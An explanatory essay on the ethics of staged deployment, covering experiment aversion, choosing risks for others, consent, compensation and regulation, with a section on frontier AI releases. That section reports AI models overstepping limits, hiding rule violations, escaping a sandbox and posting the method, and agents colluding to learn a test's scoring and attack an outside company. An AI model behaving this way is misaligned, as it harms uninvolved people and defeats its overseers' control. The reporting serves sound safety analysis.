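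They ran 16 studies of this kind with 5,873 participants, mostly members of the public but also clinicians at Geisinger, a large American health system. The clinicians objected about as strongly as everyone else, and education and scientific literacy made almost no difference. Outside medicine the effect was weaker, but it appeared in six of seven scenarios. In one about driverless vehicle design, 11.5% of people objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to an experiment comparing the two.

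Participants in four of the studies explained their ratings. Among those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that the people affected hadn't agreed to it or even known about it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, though neither story mentioned consent. And 24% objected to experimenting on people, "playing with lives" or treating them like "guinea pigs", the phrase Washington's mayor-elect used about robotaxis. Only one of 791 participants made this complaint about an untested policy. Some people also assumed that experts already knew what worked, or should know. Meyer and colleagues found that no single reason explained most of the effect.

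Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose an experiment gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the experiment, even if none of them objects to experiments in general. The driverless-vehicle figures fit this explanation. The shares who objected to the two policies, 11.5% and 19%, add up to 30.5%, slightly more than the 28% who objected to the experiment. In the other six non-medical scenarios, objections to the experiment were either below the sum for the two policies or within half a percentage point of it. These results don't prove the explanation, because the sum overstates how many people dislike at least one policy if some dislike both.

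A better test compares a person's rating of the experiment with the same person's rating of the policy they like less. Each participant had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues matched ratings statistically to estimate the comparison. For the seven non-medical scenarios, the less-liked policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so there was no aversion to the experiment on average. The aversion persisted in the scenarios about hospital infections and blood-pressure drugs, which Dietvorst and colleagues attributed to the wording. In the infection scenario, only the director who runs the experiment knowingly leaves some patients without a poster that might save them, and in the drug scenario, only the doctor who runs an experiment seems unsure how to treat people.

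In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues, some of whom were on the first team, then asked 1,955 people to rate and rank all three options.

| Scenario | Average rating of the experiment | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.33 | 3.63 | 37% | 46% |
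| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.47 | 3.86 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic tests | 3.17 | 3.65 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.36 | 3.77 | 34% | 49% |
| Driverless vehicles | 3.62 | 3.31 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people on average preferred to give everyone the policy they liked less rather than run an experiment to find out which was better. The four included genetic tests and retirement plans, where the statistical matching had found no aversion to experiments. Driverless vehicles were the exception, and Heck and colleagues could not say why. More people ranked the drug experiment best than worst, but its average rating was low because those who disliked it disliked it strongly.

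Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis retested the finding in 2023. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they were responding to the 2019 paper's warning that policymakers who expect objections might skip trials or run them in secret. They found the same aversion when they repeated one of the original studies, but overall they did not find it in six modified versions, and they concluded that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the modified versions changed too much at once for anyone to tell which change had made the difference. For example, participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor and answered six questions instead of one. The reply also pointed out that some of the six questions did show aversion.

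The largest recent study covers the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when trials were in the news every day and it was clear that experts did not yet know the right treatment. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians about trials of measures such as vaccines, mask rules and school reopening. Depending on the scenario and the sample, 28% to 57% rated the trial below both options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. People were no less averse to Covid trials than to other trials.

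People reacted less strongly to a milder scenario. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* describes a public survey about a trial of a common food supplement, in which researchers assign patients to groups before asking for consent. Most respondents found the design acceptable, whether or not the description used the usual language of trials.

A sizeable minority dislikes some trials simply because they are trials. The evidence for this is clearest in medicine and weakest for driverless vehicles. The studies compare options that people already find acceptable, so they don't show how people judge a trial meant to find out whether a new option hurts anyone, or one in which the people hurt are passers-by. If councillors expect complaints about experiments, they may be tempted to put driverless buses on every street at once and present it as a policy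 rather than an experiment. That would expose more people to any risk and leave no streets with ordinary buses for comparison.

### Choosing risks for other people

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies covering 7,576 participants. Each study compared the risks people took for themselves with those they took on behalf of someone who had no say. The paper reports the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g), and a positive number means people took more risk for others.

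| Kind of decision | Results combined | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Personal relationships | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.85 |
| Medical | 11 | −0.30 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Financial | 31 | 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.17 |
| Any decision with only losses at stake | 12 | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |
| Any decision offering a gain but with a possible loss | 29 | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 |

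On average, people take about as much risk for others as for themselves, because they are bolder for a friend in matters such as starting a relationship but more cautious for someone else in medical ones. The medical difference is modest. If choices follow a bell curve, about 62% of people choosing for someone else are more cautious than the average person choosing for themselves (50% would mean no difference). Batteux and colleagues suggest that people deciding for others do what society approves of, being careful with health and adventurous in love. Fear of blame may also influence these choices.

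The last row of the table is the closest match to a bus trial, which offers better transport and a chance of injury. That row shows no clear difference between choosing for others and choosing for oneself. Councillors who think of the trial mainly as a way to avoid injuries might be more careful with other people than with themselves. A later meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu (2020) found that people take slightly more risk for others on average, so the average difference may not be exactly zero, but it is close to zero in both reviews.

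How people learn about the risk may matter too. *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that people chose more cautiously for others when they had learned the odds from experience, but not when they also had a description of the odds. Councils in a staged deployment learn mostly from experience. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, an earlier experiment by Batteux's team, suggests that who bears the risk also matters. When people chose for a stranger, cautious people took more risk than they would for themselves and bold people took less, but neither group did so when choosing for a friend.

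There is less evidence on accountability. In one investment experiment in the review, people took more risk with others' money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when they were accountable for their choices. In another, where the owner of the money got feedback on the investor's choices, people took less risk for the owner than for themselves. Batteux and colleagues found too few such studies to combine. They had only five results on choices made for a group, and these choices did not differ clearly from those made for one stranger. They had no results on choices made by a group. Groups did decide in the laboratory votes on trials described earlier, but those voters risked only their own payoffs and one another's.

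Little of this research tests lasting harm. All but one of the financial studies involved sums of two or three digits, and when participants received real money, it was usually less than ten units of the local currency. The medical scenarios could involve life or death, but they were hypothetical. Batteux and colleagues did not compare reversible and irreversible harms.

These studies also differ from the bus example because people choose on behalf of someone who may either gain or lose. On the bus route, outsiders can only lose, while the people deciding can only gain. A councillor who is careful with a client's savings could still give little weight to a stranger whose interests conflict with the better bus service the council wants.

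### Whom the council can ask

Consent is the usual safeguard in medical research. On the bus route, a passenger who boards knowing that the bus is new and driverless comes close to giving consent. That consent is weaker if the council has removed every ordinary bus and the passenger has no car. Pedestrians near the route are exposed to the risk without having agreed to it.

Requiring every pedestrian's consent would give each one the veto that van de Poel objects to, and somebody would probably use it. If each of the twenty outsiders had a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all twenty would agree only 36% of the time. With a thousand pedestrians who were each 99% likely to agree, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 1 in 23,000.

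To get round this, the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that organisers publish what a rational person would need to know, and that a group representing people with similar interests and exposure consent for them. Van de Poel replies that the proposal is too strict if the group must be unanimous, and that a majority decision is no longer informed consent, though it may be justified in other ways. In the bus example, the five councillors were elected by the district and don't represent the twenty outsiders in the next town, so a representative group would also need members from there.

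In medical research, bystanders are people whom a study puts at risk even though they are not enrolled in it. Jonathan Kimmelman wrote about this problem in 2005, and in 2018 he, Seema Shah and colleagues returned to it after serving on an expert panel about Zika virus. The panel had considered whether researchers could deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The volunteers could consent, but they might infect their sexual partners, and the virus can severely harm a foetus. The panel concluded that such a study might be justifiable under certain conditions but would be premature.

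American federal regulations mention only a duty to minimise risks to research subjects, according to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, so some writers doubt that researchers and ethics boards should consider anyone else. Others argue that researchers have a general duty not to cause harm, which covers bystanders whenever researchers can identify and prevent the risk. For example, a participant's phone or sensor may record people nearby, according to *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research*. In the same paper, one Latino participant worried that location tracking could create legal risks for undocumented people travelling with a participant.

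Under rules like these, an ethics board reviewing the bus trial could protect the passengers carefully but ignore the pedestrians, giving outsiders a weight of zero in the terms of the last section.

### Weighing the risk against what society learns

Another approach is to weigh the risk against the value of the knowledge. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* notes that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, requires a study's importance to outweigh the risks and burdens to its subjects. In *The social value of clinical research*, Habets, van Delden and Bredenoord (2014) consider the first tests of a drug in humans, from which the participants expect no medical benefit. Only the value to society can justify the risk in these tests, so they would call the comparison a "risk-value assessment".

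The outsiders are in the same position as those participants, except that they never volunteered. By the last section's figures, the trial passes if the board can withdraw the buses and would do so after bad results. It fails if the board can't withdraw them, and it also fails if the board could but wouldn't, because information that nobody will act on has no value to society, at least within the district. A reviewer should therefore ask the board before the trial what result would make it withdraw the buses.

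A trial can be unfair to the people who bear its risk even if its total gains exceed its total losses. *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research* quotes the Belmont Report, which set out principles for American research in 1978, as saying that risks and benefits to the immediate subject "will normally carry special weight". Under the report's principle of justice, researchers also should not expose vulnerable groups to research that will benefit only others. Giving the outsiders special weight would mean counting their losses more than once. If society can withdraw the buses, the trial would still pass with the outsiders' losses counted six times, because the expected loss in the first period would be 31 and the later gains are worth 31.5 today.

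### Paying people for the risk

The voters could share those gains with the outsiders by paying each of them 0.3, their expected loss, as compensation before the trial. That would cost 6 in total, 1 more than the voters gain in the first period, but their later gains would easily cover the difference. If only a few outsiders are harmed, though, the payments slightly overcompensate everyone else and cover little of what the injured lose.

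Paying only the injured is fairer, but a single district with dangerous buses could not afford the 20 it would owe. A hundred councils could pool their money. Thirty would have dangerous buses and owe 600 in total. The hundred would gain 500 in the first period, and the seventy with safe buses would gain another 350 in the second, so the pool could pay all the injured in full.

It could not do so if the councils were unable to withdraw the buses, because the injuries would then come to 6,000 and the councils' total gains to only 5,000, with later periods discounted as before.

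A fund's administrators also have to work out whom to pay. Being hit by a bus is easy to prove, but many harms are illnesses that also have other causes. If a product raises the rate of an illness by half, it causes only a third of the cases among exposed people, and often nobody can tell which ones. Money can't compensate people who die, although it can help their families.

### A justification each person could accept

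Some philosophers object to adding up gains and losses across people at all. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. On this view, a council that endangers a pedestrian must be able to give that pedestrian a justification for the risk, and a larger total gain for other people isn't enough.

Contractualists disagree about when to make the comparison. Some compare people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Each outsider expects to lose 0.3 from a reversible trial. Each voter expects to gain 1 in the first period and 0.7 in each later one, which is worth 7.3 in total in today's terms. Each voter would therefore lose more from a ban than any outsider would from the trial, so on this version the trial is acceptable. It would also be acceptable with 2,000 outsiders instead of twenty,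 even though the outsiders would then expect to lose 600 in total and the voters would expect to gain only 36.5.

Other contractualists look at what actually happens to each person. If dangerous buses kill one pedestrian, that person has a far stronger complaint than any passenger whose journey would have been slower without them. This view protects people who suffer serious harm, but applied strictly it would also ban ordinary buses, because they sometimes kill pedestrians.

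The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a position between these. He argues that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A driver endangers pedestrians but also accepts danger from other drivers, and all of them benefit from having roads. The outsiders in the bus example get nothing in return, so the trial fails this test. It could pass if the next town could adopt the buses after a successful trial. A gain of about 0.05 per period for each outsider, starting in the second period, would offset the expected loss of 0.3. An agreement to share the technology, or to run the next risky trial in the voters' own district, might therefore make the trial fairer than a public consultation would.

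### Van de Poel's conditions and the ability to stop

Van de Poel combines parts of all these positions. He sorted the articles of three research codes, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, under four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. He then adapted them to technology, where the risks are often shared and sometimes unknown. For example, medical codes require a favourable balance of benefit and risk, but he requires only a reasonable expectation of some social benefit, because nobody can calculate a balance for a truly new technology. This test is weak, because a board could almost ignore the outsiders and still meet it.

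Many of his other conditions rely on somebody being able to stop.

| Condition | How the council could meet it | What remains if nobody can withdraw the buses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the risks | Record injuries to pedestrians as well as passengers | A warning for streets and towns without the buses |
| Be able and willing to stop or adapt | Keep the old buses and decide beforehand what would bring them back | Only repairs |
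| Scale up deliberately | Begin on a few streets | Protection for the other streets, unless the harm spreads |
| Avoid lock-in | Keep the drivers and avoid relying on one supplier | Nothing |
| Let those exposed influence the trial | Give the next town a say in the routes and in stopping | A say before the start and over expansion |
| Let them withdraw | Keep a safe walking route that avoids the buses | The same route, if the buses never spread to it |
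| Reverse the harm or compensate for it | Treat the injured and pay them from a fund | A bill that grows every period |

People can find it hard to withdraw from a trial even when its organisers can stop it. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where an employee may be able to avoid an unwanted system only by resigning.

The council can meet several of the conditions even if it cannot stop the deployment. It can run laboratory and field tests first, tell people about the risks, seek approval from a legitimate body, protect vulnerable people and share the burdens fairly. If a deployment is irreversible, protection depends mostly on these conditions, and the council has to meet them before it has learned much from use. Approval by the district's own council would then be particularly weak protection for the outsiders, because they could not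 persuade a later council to reverse the decision.

Van de Poel treats each condition on the list as a duty that stronger moral reasons can override, and he expects people to revise the list as they use it. He doesn't say how much each condition should count, so two councils could apply the list conscientiously and still disagree about the same trial. One might accept a permanent installation because it expects large benefits, while the other might refuse because pedestrians could never withdraw.

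*The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, notes that the word "experiment" suggests that somebody can cancel or adjust the technology, or that people can withdraw from it. By that standard, releasing something that spreads by itself and that nobody can recall is not an experiment, even if the organisers start with one street and watch it closely.

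## Choosing who is exposed first

After a council decides how many people to expose in the first stage, it still has to decide which people. Suppose it can start the driverless buses either near a retirement village or on a university campus, and either plan would expose 1,000 people equally quickly. If the buses are dangerous, each villager has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury and each student a 1 in 10,000 chance. Starting at the village would then have a 63% chance of revealing the danger, compared with 10% on the campus, but it would also injure ten times as many people on average (one rather than 0.1).

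The council could also choose people based on what risks they have accepted, what they stand to gain, who employs them or whom they can protect.

| First group | What the council learns | Who bears the harm | Does the result carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who accept the risk | Whether the buses work for willing, alert passengers | The volunteers, and pedestrians who accepted nothing | Poorly, if later passengers are frailer or less careful |
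| Residents without a car, who have most to gain | How large the benefit can be | People with few alternatives, and pedestrians | The risk may, but later passengers gain less |
| The bus company's staff | Faults that experts notice and can describe | Staff, who may not feel free to refuse, and pedestrians | Poorly, because staff know how to avoid trouble |
| Ambulance crews, who practise stopping a bus in the depot | How to limit the damage when something goes wrong | Hardly anyone, while the buses stay in the depot | The crews' skills help everyone, but a depot is not a street |

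### Volunteers, then patients

Drug developers usually start with volunteers and move on to people who might benefit. In phase 1, doctors give a new drug to roughly 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy and paid, to find out how the body handles it and what dose is safe. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. In phase 4, they follow ordinary patients after the drug is on sale.

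Healthy volunteers bear all the medical risk of phase 1 and get no medical benefit. Testing a drug on them reveals only some of its risks. If none of fifty volunteers has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. Volunteers also differ from the eventual patients, who are often older and on other medicines. Intussusception mainly affects small children, so even a very large trial of RotaShield in adults would have been very unlikely to reveal that the vaccine could cause it.

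Even in a small group of volunteers, treating one person first and waiting can protect the others. In London in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men an experimental antibody called TGN1412, starting each man about ten minutes after the previous one. Monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times as large. All six men suffered organ failure, though all survived. If the doctors had treated one man and waited a day, they could have spared the other five. European regulators now advise developers to leave a gap between dosing the first person and the next.

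Many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people, so their phase 1 trials enrol patients, often those for whom standard treatment has failed. These patients have the most to gain, and doctors learn how the drug behaves in people with the disease. But it can be hard to tell a side effect from the illness. And a risk worth taking for someone with months to live may be unacceptable for a patient whose cancer was caught early, even if the trial measured it perfectly.

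### The deployer's own staff

Software firms often start with their own employees, as Microsoft does with Office. Employees can describe a fault precisely, and the company bears much of the damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, also started with employees in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a new precaution. Before most staff could use an early version as an agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), a small group spent 24 hours testing it for signs that it might act against the company. The group found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and Anthropic released the model to its staff on February 24.

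The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, during internal use, when Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. One version published internal technical material that a colleague had not wanted published. When a researcher asked another version to stop one test job, it stopped similar jobs for every user. In rare cases the model broke a rule and then hid what it had done.

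Anthropic found clear cases of such concealment in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool. If the rate were one in a million, a test of 100,000 sessions would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. The 24-hour review also had few testers, who could not easily imitate the long sessions on networked computers where the incidents tended to happen.

The staff stage therefore gave Anthropic evidence that its tests had not provided, and time to retrain the model before most outsiders used it. But it could not show what criminals would do with the model, because the employees weren't trying to commit crimes. Some effects also reached beyond the company. In one test, an early version got round a security barrier and then posted details of how it had done so on public websites.

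### Giving defenders a head start

Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. This ability helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. After finding a flaw, an attacker only has to write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it.

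This is the case for giving defenders the model first. Volunteers and staff make later stages safer by supplying evidence about the product, but defenders can do so even if nobody learns anything new about the model, because they repair what it could otherwise be used to attack.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a game with three players. An AI company first chooses a window, the number of weeks that defenders have a new model before attackers do. A window of zero is a public release. The company can also withhold the model from both sides. Over 48 weeks, a defender then races to patch the same flaws that an attacker is trying to exploit. Each takes one action a week, and its chance of success depends on the model they have. Once a patch is out, users take about nine weeks to install it, and the attacker can study it to find the flaw it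 fixes.

The average wait for each step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. Adding up the waits for a single flaw, with the chances that Landolt and colleagues use, gives these averages:

| Model in use | Weeks until an attack is ready | Weeks until a patch is out |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both have o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
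| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

When the attacker and the defender both move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the patch comes three weeks sooner but the attack comes almost five weeks sooner. If only the defender gets the new model, the patch comes before the attack.

In the full game, when both sides get each new model, the defender's losses barely change from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, but attacks become about a quarter more frequent. For the release of Mythos Preview, in a game with two flaws, the best head start for the defender is 24 weeks. This reduces the defender's losses by 3.48 compared with a public release, where 1 is the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. The company loses 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, so the net gain is 2.28.

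Landolt and colleagues tested how far this depends on the exact capabilities. They looked at four releases, each replacing one model in the table with the next, and drew 150 random sets of capabilities for each release. A limited pre-release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. The share was lowest for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which brought the smallest improvement, and highest for Mythos Preview.

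### How much weight the result can bear

The weekly chances of success are estimates from a language model, GPT-5.1; nobody has measured them. Landolt and colleagues gave the model benchmark scores and other evidence and had it answer as five imaginary experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The random draws reflect how much the five estimates differed. If GPT-5.1 overrates new models' skill at writing attacks, all five estimates will probably be too high, and the 80–95% figure doesn't account for that.

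The result depends a good deal on the estimates. By the averages in the table, the defender was ahead with the two oldest models, and the attacker overtook because the panel judged that models had improved fastest at writing attacks. Landolt and colleagues instead attribute the defender's disadvantage to the extra steps in making a patch.

Landolt and colleagues reply that the estimates determine how large the protection is, not whether there is any. That is reasonable, but it follows largely from their assumption that the game is zero-sum. Whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains, so slowing the attacker down almost certainly helps the defender. Whether the help is worth the delay remains open, and depends on the estimates and on the cost of waiting. They had no public data on that cost, and chose a value at which a limited window was best in a preliminary test. A pre-release remained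 best across the range of costs they then examined, but its ideal length changed.

Under the zero-sum assumption, the attacker also has no costs and aims only to cause damage. Landolt and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on harm, since real attackers give up when an attack isn't worthwhile. Against such attackers, a head start would probably prevent less damage, and a shorter window might be best. The model also leaves out rival companies and assumes that attackers cannot get in during the window. Because the company weighs its own cost of delay, the window it chooses may be too short for everyone else.

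### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. The terms limited their use of the model to security work.

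Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 22, 2026 reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws after about six weeks. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

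The first outside stage showed that repairing flaws, rather than finding them, now limited how much a head start could achieve. This fits the game, in which the defender's losses depended most on how fast patches were written and tested. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic said that most of the usual 90 days for repairs had yet to pass, and that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. They can both be right, but outsiders can do little to check what a stage achieved when its first users are a selected group working in confidence.

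On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose partners by how much harm to others they could prevent. It said it was hurrying because it expected many other companies to have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months.

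Trusted partners could not show how well the model would withstand deliberate misuse. Anthropic tested that separately by paying outsiders to attack its safeguards. In over 1,000 hours they found no general way around them, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

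That nine-week period is much shorter than the 24 weeks in the game, but the two are not directly comparable, because the company in the game can only give attackers the whole model or none of it. Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, and most about biology, to a weaker model. Anthropic kept the version without the hacking safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, for its security partners.

### When a limited stage reaches outsiders

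A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the limited release of Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the group had apparently not used the model for attacks. Leaks become more likely as a stage includes more partners. If each of 50 partners has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. With 200 partners, it rises to about 87%.

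A product can also affect outsiders before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. It also found that they achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, and that some put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this group behaviour. METR's investigators had over a thousand very long records to read and left much of the analysis to AI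 agents that were often unreliable, so they may have missed things.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. A fourth case, from January, came to light in August. In all four cases, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left it connected to the internet.

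The people affected had no part in the tests. One model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and it then got into a security company's database. Another mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records. A third stopped when it recognised that the systems were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of the test.

At first Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were too ready to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and too willing to risk harm to finish a task. When Anthropic recreated one of the cases in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The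 company's usual checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, and it has since added tests for it.

The first three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A company that runs this many tests should expect to cause even a harm that rare. The earliest stage was also the least protected, because these tests ran without the safeguards that the public versions have, as is usual when a company measures what a model can do. A computer with no network connection would have been a sensible place to look for a harm that can spread, and the testers believed they had one. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

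### Publishing the weights

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early model that wrote realistic paragraphs, in stages, giving the public weaker versions first. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February. It then published larger versions, ending on November 5 with the full model, which has about 1.5 billion weights (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases allowed for analysis of risks and benefits as the models grew.

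During those nine months, OpenAI learned that people found the model's writing convincing and that text from larger versions was harder to identify as machine-made. It saw no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and thought misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable. A few months without clear signs of misuse of a small version were therefore weak evidence about the largest. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute, praised the gradual approach in MIT Technology Review but doubted that the fanfare was warranted. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, wanted the staged release partly as practice for more dangerous models.

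In August OpenAI said that misuse of the second-largest version might change its plans for the largest. It could still have cancelled the next stage, but not recalled the versions already in circulation. People can copy weights, run them on their own computers and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can't see what they do with it, repair their copies or switch them off. A developer can withdraw a model that users reach through its own service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after an order from the US government. Anthropic later restored them.

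Giving a model's weights to a small group first is only a partial safeguard, because any member can leak them. A company can close the account if someone leaks access to a hosted model, but leaked weights turn the limited stage into a full release, and a warning can then only help everyone else prepare.

Publishing a model's weights also has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. Researchers can examine the model without permission, and small organisations that no company would choose as a partner can use it to find their own flaws. A developer who wants those benefits should still publish only after every stage whose results might change its decision. But it may not be able to wait long for those results. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that determined people could build a similar model themselves, and once a rival publishes comparable weights, keeping its own private prevents much less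 harm.

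## Rules that set the pace of deployment

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves who got their models first and when everyone else got them. A company may decide badly for other people because it doesn't bear all the harm, or because it is more confident than they are that no harm will occur. A regulator can tax the company, hold it liable, limit how fast it expands deployment or order it to stop.

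### Limiting the size of the first stage

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a company that can release a product to everyone at once or test it on m people first. The chance that the test is informative is

(m/κ)^α,

up to a maximum of 1. Here κ is the number of people who make an informative result certain, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the benefit of adding more people shrinks. After an uninformative test, beliefs stay where they were.

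In a district of 100,000 people, with κ = 100,000 and α = 0.5, a test on 1,000 people has a 10% chance of being informative, and a test on 25,000 has a 50% chance. As before, the buses bring a benefit of 1 per person each period, dangerous buses do damage of 4, and a gain next period counts for 90% as much as the same gain today. Suppose society puts the chance of danger at 50% and an informative test shows for certain whether the buses are dangerous.

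Each person in the test then costs society an expected 1. An informative test has a 50% chance of clearing the buses for everyone, which is worth 0.45 per person today. The best test size is

m = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

where N is the population and Λ is the later gain divided by the present loss, here 0.45. This gives 5,063 people and a 22.5% chance of an informative result.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model some test is always worth running, whereas in Gans's model a small trial could be worse than none. The difference comes from their formula for evidence, under which a test on one person has a 0.3% chance of being informative. That is about thirty times the chance of seeing an injury that affects 1 person in 10,000. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out the fixed cost of setting up a test. They note that if it were included, some products would be neither tested nor released.

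### Why taxes fall short

A company that collects the fares but bears almost none of the damage would deploy the buses everywhere at once. The usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the company and society agreed about the danger, taxing harm after it happened would lead the company to run exactly the test society wants.

But companies and society may disagree about AI's risks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that the only way to deal properly with them is "to ship product and learn", while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about them. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that companies are at least as optimistic as society. An optimistic company expects a smaller tax bill, so it tests on more people.

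The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, which is 2 per person in the test. The company would then pay the right amount, but it would still overestimate the chance that the test will show the buses are safe.

| Company's estimate of the chance of danger | People in the test, with a tax on actual harm | People in the test, with a tax on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the same as society's) | 5,063 | 5,063 |
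| 40% | 20,250 | 7,290 |
| 30% | 100,000 | 9,923 |

If society's estimate is right, a test on 20,250 people does as much expected harm as good. The tax on expected harm works much better because it leads to a test on 7,290 people, which still achieves 96% of the best possible gain. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator could remove the remaining error by charging optimistic companies more. But the regulator can't observe what a company believes, and every company would claim to be pessimistic to pay less.

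One proposal is approval in two stages. If the regulator expects more benefit than harm, it allows a full release. Otherwise it allows only a test, limited to the size that is best for society, and then either approves the product for everyone or orders the company to withdraw it. Any company at least as optimistic as the regulator will expand up to the limit, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the company believes. The limit also works when a company has too little money to pay for a disaster (the judgment-proof problem), whereas a tax on actual harm does not.

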